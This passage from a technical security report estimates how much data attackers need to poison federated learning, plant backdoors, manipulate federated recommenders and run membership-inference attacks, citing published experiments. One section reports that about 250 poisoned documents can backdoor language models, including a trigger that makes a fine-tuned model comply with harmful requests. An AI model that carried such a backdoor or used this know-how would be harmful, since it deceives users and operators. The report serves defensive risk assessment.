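| 100 | $10,000 | 33.10% | 27.33% | 34.15% | 41.73% |

Under the median, one client's data provides 97% of the total gain between having no data and having 100 compromised clients. The curve is still flat after the first client even though accuracy is more than 20 points above chance, so the floor at chance accuracy does not fully explain the flatness.

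Under norm bounding, by contrast, one client's data provides only 28% of the total gain and five clients' data provides 72%, and accuracy keeps falling as the attacker gets more data. However, fake clients without data already do a lot of damage under this rule. One reason, found by Mozaffari and colleagues, is that honest updates become shorter than the threshold late in training, while malicious updates still have the maximum length and so count for more.

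Data matters most under Multi-Krum. Fake clients without data lowered accuracy by just 1.32 points, because their updates were easy to distinguish from honest ones. Adding one client's data lowered accuracy by another 33.88 points. An assessor who tests Multi-Krum only against attackers without data would badly overestimate its protection.

### Marginal gain per dollar

The marginal gain per dollar falls quickly under both the median and norm bounding:

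| Step | Median, 20% malicious: extra cost | Points lost per extra $100 | Norm bounding, 10% malicious: extra cost | Points lost per extra $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From no data to 1 client | −$1 | No extra cost | −$1 | No extra cost |
| From 1 to 3 clients | $50 | 3.2 | $189 | 1.7 |
| From 3 to 5 clients | $200 | 0.1 | $200 | 0.7 |
| From 5 clients to all malicious clients | $19,500 | 0.005 | $9,500 | 0.03 |

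The first client's data is free in this calculation because an attacker who buys 250 hijacked devices to use as fake clients would get, on average, two or three with genuine data anyway. The chance of getting at least one is about 92%. The formula does not account for chance variation in this number. An attacker who buys 300 devices to get three with data has only a 58% chance of getting at least three. The formula also omits the cost of training the generative model and keeping the devices under control.

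Extra money does more damage when spent on participants than on data. Under norm bounding, an attacker with one client's data and 10% of the participants spends $111 and lowers accuracy to 49.46%. Doubling the share of participants to 20% costs another $139 and lowers accuracy to 22.05%, or about 20 points per $100. By comparison, the $10,000 attack with 100 compromised clients leaves accuracy at 41.73%. These figures assume that each participant costs $1. If the server checks new participants carefully, they may cost far more, and data may become the better purchase.

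### Reasons for caution about the first client

The difference between zero and one compromised client can't be attributed to genuine data alone, because the attack method also changed. The attacker without data used Cao and Gong's method, while the others used a method that estimates honest updates. A cleaner test would also run the estimation method on unrelated public images. Mozaffari and colleagues note that representative public data could replace the compromised clients, but they didn't test this. Cao and Gong also left the use of data from a similar task to future work. We therefore don't know how much an attacker would gain from loosely related records that are free to download.

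The strength of the attack also depends heavily on how the attacker uses the data. In one test, the attacker had five compromised clients and 106 fake ones, and gave the fake clients copies of the genuine images instead of synthetic ones. Accuracy under the median was 65.09%, compared with 33.48% for synthetic images and 49.04% for the attacker without data. The attack was also weaker than the one without data under the trimmed mean and norm bounding. Mozaffari and colleagues explain that the fake clients' updates were too similar, which left the attacker with a poor idea of which updates the rule would accept. The synthetic images contained no new information about the population, but they made the fake clients more varied. An older type of image generator worked nearly as well, with an accuracy of 34.72% under the median.

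In the last row of each table, compromising 200 of 1,000 clients leaves only 800 honest ones to train the model, while the attackers who rely on fake clients leave at least 995. Some of the extra damage may come from the lost training data, though this effect is probably small.

On a second dataset, however, data from a few clients helped the attacker far less than complete compromise did. FEMNIST consists of handwritten characters in 62 classes, and Mozaffari and colleagues treated its 3,400 writers as clients. With 30% malicious clients and a looser form of norm bounding ($\tau = 2$), accuracy was 70.45% when the attacker had no data and 69.88% when it had data from 17 writers. Accuracy fell to 52.91% when the attacker compromised 1,020 writers, at an assumed cost of $102,000. The data from 17 writers thus produced only 3% of the additional accuracy loss that compromising 1,020 writers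 did. Random guessing would score under 2%, so the attacks were not limited by how far accuracy could fall.

It is unclear why the synthetic characters helped so little. Seventeen writers may represent 3,400 poorly, but under median aggregation the same 17 provided 82% of the total gain. An assessor shouldn't assume the CIFAR-10 result applies to another system without testing that system's aggregation rule on similar data.

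### How many clients can an attacker control?

In the attacks on robust rules described above, the attacker controls about 9% to 30% of participants. Shejwalkar and colleagues argued in 2021 that such shares are unrealistic for large phone-based systems. Google's keyboard app had about a billion installations, so 25% would mean 250 million phones. An attacker would have to buy phones for about $25 each and break their security, rent a large hidden botnet, or take over a popular app. The attacker would then have to avoid detection and employ engineers to keep up with software changes. Buying even 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million. Newly bought phones would also contain no user data, so the attacker would gain control of participants but no genuine data.

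They set different limits on the share of clients an attacker could realistically compromise, depending on the kind of attack. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the software on the device and can write any update, and they set the limit at 0.01%. In data poisoning, the attacker can change only the records, and the genuine software computes the update. This requires less access, so they set the limit at 0.1%.

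Within these limits, they found fairly small losses on CIFAR-10 even with plain averaging. Model poisoning reduced accuracy from 86.6% to 82.9%, and data poisoning reduced it to 85.1%. On shopping records, model poisoning reduced accuracy from 85.4% to 76.4%, and data poisoning had almost no effect. Their figures for handwritten characters are inconsistent. The introduction gives losses of 10 points for model poisoning and 2 for data poisoning, but the results section gives about 2 and 5, respectively.

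Robust rules performed much better. At realistic shares of compromised clients, no attack reduced accuracy by more than 1% on any of the three datasets under norm bounding, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean. Even with 1% compromised clients, accuracy fell by less than 1% in most settings. In a longer test, with 0.1% compromised clients over 5,000 rounds, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were unaffected, and accuracy under norm bounding fell by less than 5%.

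The result for robust rules is more convincing than the one for plain averaging. In Shejwalkar and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, the server picked 25 clients in each of 1,000 rounds, so an attacker with 0.01% of clients would take part only two or three times during training. Real systems can pick up to 5,000 clients per round, according to the same paper, which would give the attacker about a 39% chance of taking part in each round. The researchers found that larger rounds strengthen model poisoning under plain averaging but have no noticeable effect under robust rules.

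Cao and Gong raised another objection to the claim about plain averaging. A compromised client might take part near the end of training, when the model has little time to recover. Shejwalkar and colleagues' measure of damage would miss this, because they recorded the highest accuracy in any round. That measure is fair if the server tests the model regularly and keeps the best version, but the damage could be much worse if the server releases the last version.

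### Capping each client's data

A data poisoner can make its updates more harmful by training on more mislabelled records, and the extra records need not be genuine. Shejwalkar and colleagues pooled the compromised clients' records, added random noise to produce more, and changed the labels. In their main tests, each compromised client had 20,000 to 50,000 such records, while an honest client had about 20 handwritten characters or 50 photos.

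A limit on the number of records per client removes most of this advantage. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 100 times the average honest client's record count a realistic maximum for the attacker, partly because phones can process only so much data in a round. With up to 1% of clients compromised, they found negligible losses on handwritten characters and photos, even with plain averaging and 1,000 times the usual number of records. On other data, plain averaging still allowed some damage. Under Multi-Krum, large poisoned datasets were counterproductive even without a limit, because the rule discarded most updates from clients with slightly more records than average.

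A cap on the number of records the client software trains on limits how much extra data helps a data poisoner. If the genuine software uses at most 500 records, a 501st helps only if it replaces a less useful one. The cap doesn't stop model poisoning, because an attacker who controls the software can skip it. Standard federated averaging also gives more weight to clients that report more records, so the server should limit the reported number too. The server can enforce that limit even if the attacker has broken into the device.

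### Where the two studies' assumptions differ

The two studies seem to disagree mostly because they describe different systems. Shejwalkar and colleagues focus on attackers who control at most 0.1% of clients, while Mozaffari and colleagues test shares from 5% to 30%. These ranges differ mainly because the studies make different assumptions about fake clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator keeps them out, and say that an operator who can't should fix this before using federated learning. Mozaffari and colleagues accept that large numbers of fake clients could not join systems like Google's keyboard or Apple's Siri, but think that applications built on third-party software may be open to them. Houmansadr co-wrote both papers.

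They also assume very different costs. A price of $1 per botnet device is plausible for a poorly secured traffic camera or router, while $25 plus the work of breaking its security is more plausible for a modern phone. In a simulation with 1,000 clients, controlling a 20% share costs a few hundred dollars at the lower price. In a system with a billion phones, the same share would require compromising 200 million phones or adding 250 million fake ones.

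An assessor should therefore first ask how hard it is to add a participant. If anyone can register a thousand clients with an emulator, the tables above are the better guide, and the operator should assume that the attacker also has data from at least one real client. If the operator checks every device, the evidence from 2021 suggests that norm bounding is enough against untargeted poisoning. *XFED* (2026) notes that successful attacks typically require control of about 20% of clients and that fake clients have to get past verification, and argues that malware spreading silently between real devices is a more realistic way to reach a large share. The 20% is an estimate of what an attack needs, and doesn't show that an attacker could control that many clients.

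Neither set of assumptions fits a small federation of hospitals or banks. In a federation of five hospitals, one dishonest member makes up 20% of participants and may have thousands of genuine records. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning impractical in such groups because the members have contracts and professionally maintained systems. They did not test this argument, which rests on deterrence and security. They did test data poisoning with 50 organisations and found negligible damage even with plain averaging, but each organisation had much less influence than one hospital in five.

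### Does newer work reduce the need for genuine data?

Recent attacks with synthetic data still start from genuine records. *PCDM* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes generating poisoned training data with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into realistic records step by step. The paper reports that, in tests with five datasets and eleven defences, this method damages the shared model more than earlier methods and triggers fewer anomaly checks. But each malicious client trains the generator on its own local data. *Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack aimed at chosen inputs. Its fake clients receive altered versions of real images, and the attacker controls 40% of the genuine clients by default. Better generators may let an attacker do more with the same records, but these papers don't show that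 generators can replace genuine records.

However, attackers may not need to pool their data. *XFED* describes an attack in which each compromised client prepares its update without communicating with the others. This is harder than a coordinated attack, but it leaves no traffic between the malicious clients for a defender to notice.

*On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) measured the value of other kinds of knowledge. Under local differential privacy, each client adds noise to its own update before sending it. The main tests had 20 clients, two of them compromised. Each client had thousands of images in nearly the same mix of classes, so even the attacker with the least knowledge had excellent data. The tests therefore show what further knowledge adds when an attacker already has good data, but they provide little evidence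 about attackers who lack it.

With plain averaging and one standard training method, the error rate on clothing images was 22.37% without an attack and 40.00% when the compromised clients sent random updates. It rose to 55.88% when those clients used their own data, and to 90.00%, the level of random guessing, when they also knew how many clients there were. Knowing the number of clients, which many systems don't keep secret, added more than 34 points to the error rate.

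Knowing the number of clients was much less useful under robust rules. With 15% of clients compromised, it raised the error rate from 32.10% to 38.68% under the trimmed mean, but lowered it from 30.58% to 22.30% under Multi-Krum, about the same as with no attack. The error rate probably fell under Multi-Krum because the attacker used the number of clients to calculate a more extreme update, which Multi-Krum discarded.

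The strongest attacker in the study could read the honest clients' noisy reports and tailor its own to them. With 15% of clients compromised, it pushed the error rate above 60% under Multi-Krum for two of the three training methods. Its advantage was less clear under the trimmed mean. On clothing images, this attacker pushed the error rate above 50%, but an attacker with only its own data reached 55.46% for one training method.

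Reading the reports requires intercepting them on the way to the server, which ordinary encryption of the connection should prevent. An assessor can therefore treat this access as a worst case, unless the server is dishonest or an attacker has broken into it. A more realistic attacker has the records of one or a few compromised clients, which encrypting the connection does not protect.

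## Targeted poisoning and backdoors: when a little data is enough

An attacker who wants the model to make one particular mistake needs less data than an attacker who has to estimate the honest participants' updates. The data must include examples of the inputs the attacker wants the model to get wrong, sometimes just one, and enough ordinary data to keep the model's other answers normal so that nobody notices. How well the attack works also depends on how many participants the attacker controls and what data the honest participants have. As with untargeted poisoning, the evidence on collaborative training comes from simulations.

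### One record can be enough

Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, wrote the attacker's goal as

$$\max_{w} \sum_{i=1}^{r} \mathbb{1}\left[f(x_i; w) = \tau_i\right]$$

Here $f(x_i; w)$ is the answer that a model with parameters $w$ gives for the input $x_i$, and $\tau_i$ is the wrong answer the attacker wants. The bracket equals 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise, so the attacker maximises the number of successes among $r$ chosen inputs. Bhagoji and colleagues use the term "auxiliary data" only for these $r$ inputs. Their attacker also had a genuine participant's training records, which also count as auxiliary data in this report.

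In the main test, ten participants trained a classifier on 60,000 small photos of clothes and shoes. One participant was malicious and wanted the model to call a single photo of a sandal a sneaker. It trained on that photo with the wrong label and multiplied its update by ten, to make up for the update being averaged with the others. Within a few rounds the shared model was highly confident that the sandal was a sneaker, and its final accuracy on other photos was still good.

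The ordinary data helped hide the attack. A server that tested each update separately would have caught the simple version, because the malicious update alone produced a much less accurate model. A stealthier version avoided detection in most rounds by also training on the participant's genuine photos and keeping its update similar to honest ones. A fake client would need a substitute for those photos, such as a public dataset.

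The attack failed when the attacker could poison data but not directly control the update, even with about as many mislabelled records as a participant's whole dataset. Later work found an exception for rare inputs.

### Rare inputs, and who else has them

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, proposed backdoors that use inputs the model would normally classify correctly but that rarely occur in the training data. A set of labelled examples is a $p$-edge-case set if $P_X(x) \le p$ for every input $x$ in it, where $P_X$ is the distribution of inputs and $p$ is small. For example, CIFAR-10 includes images of airplanes, but none in Southwest Airlines colours. The researchers collected photos of Southwest planes and labelled them "truck". In another test, they labelled positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative.

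An attacker may be able to find rare inputs, such as photos of planes, online for free. These also work better than common inputs, because honest clients have few or no records that would correct the mistake the attacker teaches the model. With rare inputs, poisoning the data was often enough on its own, although Krum and Multi-Krum mostly stopped attacks that did only this. Attackers who also controlled the software got past all five defences tested.

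The attacker still needed ordinary data, because the attack was weak when the malicious client trained only on rare examples. It was also weak when the client had too few rare examples, and it worked well when they made up more than half of a mixed dataset. An attacker could therefore plausibly carry out this attack with a compromised client's own records and a similar or somewhat larger number of photos from the internet.

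Wang and colleagues then gave some of the rare examples to honest clients, with correct labels. They compared an attacker with all the examples to attackers with 50% and 10% of them. The backdoor became weaker in all five tasks as the honest clients' share grew, though it was still fairly strong at 50%. Honest training on the same inputs probably erases the mistake.

However, the experiment divided up a fixed set of examples, so giving the honest clients more left the attacker with fewer. We can't tell how much of the decline came from each change. A cleaner test would keep the attacker's examples the same and only give the honest clients more correctly labelled ones.

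The value of the attacker's data probably depends on what data the other participants hold. A hundred mislabelled scans of a rare disease should do more damage in a federation where no other hospital has a case than in one where three others have a hundred cases each. An assessor can ask every participant how many records of a sensitive type it has without asking it to share them.

Some aggregation rules may remove this natural protection. When Wang and colleagues gave Southwest photos to ten honest clients as well as the attacker, Krum rejected every update from all of them, including the honest clients who could have taught the model the correct label.

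### Differences between clients' data

*A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (Lai, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who pools the records of several compromised clients and trains a backdoored model on them. All the compromised clients then pull the shared model towards the backdoored one. The backdoor responds to a trigger, such as a fixed term in a text or a slight warping of an image.

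They argue that this is easier when honest clients have very different data, because honest updates partly cancel out. Suppose 100 honest clients each send an update of length 1. The sum has length 100 if all the updates point the same way, but only √100 = 10 if they are all at right angles to each other. If ten malicious clients send identical updates of length 1, their sum also has length 10, so they have a tenth of the honest clients' influence in the first case and equal influence in the second.

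The measured effect was much smaller than this example suggests. Diversity in clients' data helps the attacker somewhat, but the attack doesn't depend on it. With 1% of clients compromised, the backdoor worked 83.33% of the time on average when clients' data differed most, and 79.89% when it differed least. One of the three training methods showed a slight trend in the opposite direction.

The attack also worked with very few compromised clients. Among the quarter of honest clients most affected, the average success rate was 86.12% with 0.5% of clients compromised and 74.65% with 0.1%. These figures overstate the typical client's risk because the researchers chose that quarter after measuring the results. In one test with 0.1% compromised, adding noise or bounding the updates cut the success rate to 4.55%, but the model's ordinary accuracy fell by 23.83%.

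The text dataset had about a million tweets from 5,600 clients, or roughly 180 tweets per client, and the attacker used only 15% of each compromised client's tweets. Compromising 0.1% of clients (five) would have given the attacker about 130 tweets in total, and compromising 0.5% (28) would have given about 750. This suggests that a few hundred genuine records can support a backdoor, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having more data, because the attacker gained clients and records at the same time.

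Clients whose data resembled the attacker's were at greater risk. On the handwritten characters of FEMNIST, Lai and colleagues compared each honest client's mix of labels with the attacker's, using a score of 1 for identical proportions:

| Honest clients, from most to least affected | Average similarity to the attacker's data | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 0.95 | 98.49% |
| Rest of the top 25% | 0.91 | 67.11% |
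| Rest of the top half | 0.90 | 58.21% |
| Bottom half | 0.85 | 31.60% |

This is consistent with the result for rare inputs, where honest clients weakened the attack because they had correct labels for the exact type of input that the attacker was mislabelling. The clients in the table had a similar mix of ordinary characters but no examples with the trigger, so their training did nothing to correct the backdoor, and their updates pointed in a similar direction to the attacker's. An assessor should therefore check whether honest clients have correctly labelled examples of the inputs that the attacker wants misclassified, since data that is only similar to the attacker's may increase the risk.

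### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that describing poisoned data as a percentage of the training data is misleading for language models trained centrally. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and tried to make them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

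The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The attack failed with 100 documents and worked at every size with 500. It seems to start working at a threshold somewhere between 100 and 250 documents rather than strengthening gradually, and another 250 add little.

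The same pattern held in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. Souly and colleagues taught an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests when the requests contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples they needed.

All of these experiments used central training. If the result carried over to federated fine-tuning, recruiting more honest clients would do little to dilute a backdoor, but two side results give reason to doubt that it would. First, backdoors needed more poisoned examples when the examples were packed densely into the same training steps, possibly because the model has to be trained on them in many separate steps. A compromised client's examples are concentrated in a similar way, since they affect the shared model only in rounds when the server picks that client. Second,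 further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor, and honest clients provide such training in every round. An assessor therefore shouldn't assume that 250 poisoned examples are enough to backdoor a federated system, or that fewer are safe.

### Recommender systems: data against participants

The clearest measurements of diminishing returns from data come from federated recommender systems. These systems learn a vector (a list of numbers) for every item and every user. The server shares the item vectors, while each user's device keeps that user's vector and history. An attacker who wants to get a film recommended can use malicious accounts to change its vector, but needs some idea of the users' vectors to know which change will work.

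*FedRecAttack* (Rong, Ye and colleagues, 2022) estimated users' vectors from public interactions, such as likes and comments. It used a dataset of 943 users and 100,000 film ratings, and measured how many users would see the promoted film among their top five recommendations. In the table, the attacker's data varies in the middle column, and the number of malicious accounts, as a share of users, varies in the right-hand column.

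| Level | Share of interactions known (5% malicious accounts) | Share of malicious accounts (1% of interactions known) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 94.00% | 0.11% |
| 2% | 98.18% | 0.43% |
| 3% | 98.82% | 69.02% |
| 5% | 99.36% | 94.00% |
| 10% | 99.14% | 94.75% |

The first 1% of interactions, roughly one per user, made a useless attack almost completely successful. The next 9% added only 5.14 points for the top five recommendations, slightly more than the paper's figure of less than 5%, which is correct for the top ten. By contrast, raising the share of malicious accounts from 1% to 5% added almost 94 points.

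Part of the flattening is a ceiling effect, since only 6 points were left to gain. The paper doesn't report results for more data when only 1% or 2% of accounts are malicious, where there would be much more room for improvement. Data beyond the first 1% may therefore matter more to a weaker attacker.

Some attacks on recommenders can also use computation in place of interactions, so the zero in the first row doesn't hold for every attack. In *Poisoning Deep Learning Based Recommender Model in Federated Learning Scenarios*, Rong, He and Chen (2022) replaced the users' vectors with random ones. On a larger film dataset with 6,040 users, this worked without any prior knowledge until the share of malicious accounts fell to 0.1%, or about six accounts. At that share, a version that adjusted the random vectors to imitate users unlikely to want the film still put it in the top five for 57.28% of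 users at the end of training, compared with 23.02% for the simpler version.

The design of the recommender probably explains much of the difference. FedRecAttack targeted a system with a fixed formula for matching users to items, so the attacker could change only the item vectors. Rong, He and Chen targeted one that uses a shared neural network instead, so malicious accounts could alter the network as well.

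Other attacks use public information that is easier to get than interactions. *PipAttack* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) made the promoted item resemble popular ones, which requires knowing only which items are popular. The FedRecAttack paper compared this with a simpler attack that didn't use popularity. With 10% malicious accounts, PipAttack put the promoted film in 95.13% of users' top five, and the simpler attack put it in nobody's. With 20%, both put it in everyone's. Knowing which items were popular thus did about as much as 600 extra accounts, although PipAttack also restricts how unusual its updates look, which may explain some of the gain. PipAttack noticeably damaged the system's other recommendations, whereas FedRecAttack barely affected them.

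Yan, Qiao and colleagues (2025) showed in *Spattack* how a little public knowledge can make an attack more selective. Their attacker picks a few items that the target group is likely to use, such as medications for older people, and needs no records of real users' behaviour. With 0.1% malicious accounts on the larger film dataset, the promoted item reached the top five recommendations for all target users but for only 3.82% of others. The 2022 attack with adjusted random vectors reached everyone in both groups, which is easier to notice.

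FedRecAttack reached no users in this comparison, but this is weak evidence against the value of interaction data. Yan and colleagues tested the attack with only 0.1% to 0.2% malicious accounts, and it had already failed at 1% in the paper that introduced it.

### Finding the attacker's limiting resource

An attacker's limiting resource is the one that would strengthen the attack most if the attacker could get more of it. To find it, an assessor can simulate the attack at the attacker's current data level $d$ and number of participants $m$, and then raise one at a time:

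$$G_{\text{data}} = \frac{S(d', m) - S(d, m)}{C_{\text{data}}} \qquad G_{\text{participants}} = \frac{S(d, m') - S(d, m)}{C_{\text{participants}}}$$

Here $S$ is the attack's success rate, $d'$ and $m'$ are the next levels the attacker could realistically reach, and each $C$ is the cost of reaching that level. If $G_{\text{data}}$ is larger, buying data is the better choice. If neither step helps much alone, a fourth simulation with both $d'$ and $m'$ is worthwhile, because the attacker may need both.

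Whether an attacker gains more from extra accounts or extra data depends on how much of each they already have. In the FedRecAttack table, an attacker who knows 1% of interactions gains 25 points by going from 3% to 5% malicious accounts. From there, doubling the accounts to 10% adds only 0.75 points, while doubling the known interactions to 2% adds 4.18. Accounts matter far more over most of the table, but once the attacker has enough of them, data gives the larger gain. At that point, collecting data makes even more sense if interactions are public and accounts cost money.

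Before running simulations, the assessor can often judge what limits an attack from how often the server picks the attacker's clients. Suppose it picks 56 of 5,600 clients in each round. An attacker with five clients takes part about once every 20 rounds, and one with 56 takes part in slightly less than half of all rounds. Wang and colleagues found that infrequent participation slows a backdoor but doesn't stop it if training lasts long enough, so the number of remaining rounds matters too. In a system like this, where the attacker can download suitable examples for free, the number of clients it controls is probably the main limit.

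In a federation of ten hospitals, by contrast, a dishonest member usually already has enough influence and ordinary records, as the malicious participant did in the sandal test. But if it wants the model to misdiagnose one particular patient, it may lack that patient's record.

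## Membership inference: what reference data adds in practice

An attacker who has a patient's record and some access to a model can use other people's records to judge whether the model fits the patient's record unusually well. These other records are called reference samples if they come from the same population as the training data. In experiments on centrally trained image classifiers, matching that population closely mattered more than having many comparison records, and some of the best results came from using more computation. In a small federation, an attacker may have only a few dozen records per client, but a colluding client can reveal which of those records it trained on.

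### From a loss threshold to LiRA

The low-error test described earlier, also called a loss threshold, needs reference samples only to set the cut-off for the model's error, or loss. It works poorly on records that are easy for any model, such as a clear photo of a ship, which will have a low loss whether or not the model trained on it.

The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, which Carlini and colleagues proposed in 2021, takes account of how easy each record is. It has four steps:

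1. The attacker trains many shadow models on random subsets of the reference samples. Half of these models also train on the target record.
2. The attacker notes each shadow model's confidence $p$ in the record's correct label and converts it to $\phi = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which roughly follows a normal distribution.
3. The attacker fits one normal curve to the models that trained on the record and another to those that did not.
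4. The attacker queries the real model and calculates which curve explains its confidence better:

$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\phi;\, \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma^2_{\text{in}})}{\mathcal{N}(\phi;\, \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma^2_{\text{out}})}$$

Suppose the real model is 95% confident about two records, so $\phi$ is 2.94 for both and a loss threshold would treat them identically. The first record is unusual. Shadow models that trained on it average 3.0, with a standard deviation of 1.0, and the others average 0, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The likelihood ratio is about 10, which is strong evidence of membership. The second record is typical. Shadow models that trained on it average 3.2 and the others average 2.9, both with a standard deviation of 1.0. The ratio is about 0.97, so the confidence is almost no evidence about membership.

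This online version requires the attacker to train new shadow models for each batch of target records. In the offline version, the attacker trains all the shadow models in advance, without the targets, then checks whether the real model's confidence on a target is unusually high for a non-member. Carlini and colleagues found the offline version only slightly weaker. On CIFAR-10, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it identified 7.1% of members, compared with 8.4% for the online version.

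### RMIA, a cheaper alternative

Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2024), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, proposed RMIA, which needs far fewer shadow models. The attacker divides the real model's confidence in the target record by the shadow models' average confidence in it. The attacker then calculates the same ratio for many reference samples, and counts how many of them the target record clearly beats:

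$$\text{score}(x) = \text{share of } z \text{ for which } \frac{p(x)/\bar{p}(x)}{p(z)/\bar{p}(z)} \ge \gamma$$

Here $x$ is the target record, $z$ is a reference sample, $p$ is the real model's confidence in the correct label, and $\bar{p}$ is the shadow models' average confidence in it, corrected if none of them trained on $x$. The researchers set $\gamma$ to 2.

Suppose the real model's confidence in the target record is 0.95 and the average is 0.40, a ratio of 2.38. A reference sample with values of 0.90 and 0.85 has a ratio of 1.06. The target's ratio is 2.24 times as large, so this sample counts as evidence of membership. Another sample, with values of 0.90 and 0.60, has a ratio of 1.50. The target's ratio is only 1.58 times as large, so this sample does not count. If enough samples count, for example 95% of them, the attacker classifies the target as a member.

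The attacks differ in what they require:

| Attack | Reference samples | Shadow models | New training for each batch of targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | Some non-members, to set the threshold | None | None |
| LiRA, online | Enough to train models like the target | Ideally 64 or more | Yes |
| LiRA, offline | Enough to train models like the target | Ideally dozens or more | None |
| RMIA, offline | Enough to train models like the target, plus a few hundred for comparison | 1 to 4 can be enough | None |

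Dodd, Shilov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* that each shadow model takes about as much computing to train as the target model. Small models need little computing. Carlini and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model in six minutes, so training 256 of them one after another would take about 26 hours. But if the target model cost $1 million to train, 64 shadow models would cost about $64 million.

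An attacker can train more shadow models without collecting more records. For CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues drew the training sets of all 256 models from the same 50,000 images. The number of shadow models therefore mostly reflects the attacker's computing power, and an assessor should record it separately from the data level.

### How much do more shadow models help?

Zarifzadeh and colleagues measured both attacks on CIFAR-10 in 2024. The table gives the share of members identified at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, averaged over ten target models:

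| Shadow models | LiRA, online | RMIA, offline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not possible | 1.19% |
| 2 | 0.76% | 1.71% |
| 4 | 1.38% | 2.91% |
| 127 | Not reported | 4.18% |
| 254 | 3.39% | Not reported |

LiRA became more than four times as effective when the number of models increased from 2 to 254. With four models, RMIA achieved 70% of the success rate it reached with 127. An attacker with limited computing power would therefore do better with RMIA, at least against these targets.

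Carlini and colleagues found that LiRA improved little on image classifiers beyond 64 shadow models. Its true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% was 8.4% with both 256 and 1,024 models. The gains may level off at a different point for other kinds of model. Dodd and colleagues cite tests on GPT-2 language models in which the attack kept improving up to 256 shadow models.

RMIA's advantage also depends on how the target was trained. In *ImpMIA* (2026), Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues gave LiRA and RMIA 256 shadow models each and full knowledge of the training settings. On CINIC-10, a larger dataset with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, LiRA identified 7.59% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, while RMIA identified only 0.24%. Golbari and colleagues attribute RMIA's poor result to their different training method. Results for the offline version of LiRA have also been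 inconsistent. Zarifzadeh and colleagues used the original code but got much weaker results than the 2021 paper. An assessor should therefore test more than one attack before concluding that a model is safe.

### How much do more records help?

RMIA uses reference samples both to train shadow models and for comparison. Zarifzadeh and colleagues varied only the number used for comparison. These tests used a single query per record, which makes the attack weaker than in the previous table:

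| Reference samples for comparison | True-positive rate with 254 shadow models | True-positive rate with 1 shadow model |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.32% | 0% |
| 250 | 2.23% | 0.29% |
| 2,500 | 2.26% | 0.31% |
| 12,500 | 2.28% | 0.32% |
| 25,000 | 2.26% | 0.61% |

With 254 models, the curve is flat after 250 samples. With one model, it is flat from 250 to 12,500 and then almost doubles. The reason for this jump is unclear, but it may have helped that the largest comparison set had 25,000 samples, as many as the whole group of non-members on which the researchers measured false positives. By default, they also drew the comparison samples from records they knew to be non-members, knowledge a real attacker often lacks.

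These experiments don't show how many records an attacker needs to train a useful shadow model. Carlini et al. and Zarifzadeh et al. generally trained each shadow model on about as many records as the target model, usually tens of thousands, so an assessor can't use their results to estimate how well an attacker with 500 records would do.

Larger shadow datasets can weaken an attack. In one of Golbari and colleagues' tests, the attacker didn't know what share of the candidate records were members, and trained each shadow model on 40,000 images, while the target had trained on 25,000. LiRA's true-positive rate fell from 7.59% to 5.70%. A model trained on more data usually fits each record less closely, so the shadow models probably misrepresented the target. The pool of candidates was also larger in this test, which may account for some of the drop.

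### Records from the wrong population

An attacker doesn't need any of the target model's training data to train good shadow models. Carlini and colleagues trained a target and 128 shadow models on 50,000 CINIC-10 images each. LiRA worked equally well whether the shadow models' data could overlap with the target's or was completely separate.

The result changed when Carlini and colleagues trained the target model on CIFAR-10 and the shadow models on ImageNet images of the same classes. This distribution shift lowered the attack's true-positive rate at low false-positive rates. Surprisingly, it raised the attack's average performance across all false-positive rates, which they could not explain. Anyone who measured only the average would have judged the mismatched data to be more useful to the attacker.

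Later experiments put numbers on the loss at a false-positive rate of 0.01%:

| Study and attack | Matched data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Zarifzadeh and colleagues, 2024: RMIA, offline, 4 shadow models | 2.91% | 0.22% |
| Zarifzadeh and colleagues, 2024: LiRA, offline, 4 shadow models | 0.97% | 0.03% |
| Golbari and colleagues, 2026: LiRA, online, 256 shadow models | 7.59% | 3.73% |

The shift was more severe in the 2024 tests, where the shadow models were trained on CINIC-10 and the target on CIFAR-10, than in the 2026 test, where 60% of the attacker's images still came from the same population as the target's data. In both cases, the attacks still did better than random guessing, which would identify 0.01% of members.

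RMIA identified 1.19% of members with one shadow model trained on matched data, more than five times as many as with four models trained on shifted data. An attacker with loosely related public records may therefore gain more from finding a small matched dataset than from using four times as much computing power, provided the dataset is large enough to train a shadow model.

Not knowing how the target was trained weakens the attack less. When Golbari and colleagues trained the shadow models with the wrong learning rate, batch size and training length, LiRA's true-positive rate fell from 7.59% to 5.81%. It fell to 2.27% when the attacker also had a mixed population and an unknown share of members.

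Golbari and colleagues also proposed an attack, ImpMIA, that needs no shadow models. It relies on a theoretical result that a trained network's parameters are approximately a weighted sum of contributions from its training records:

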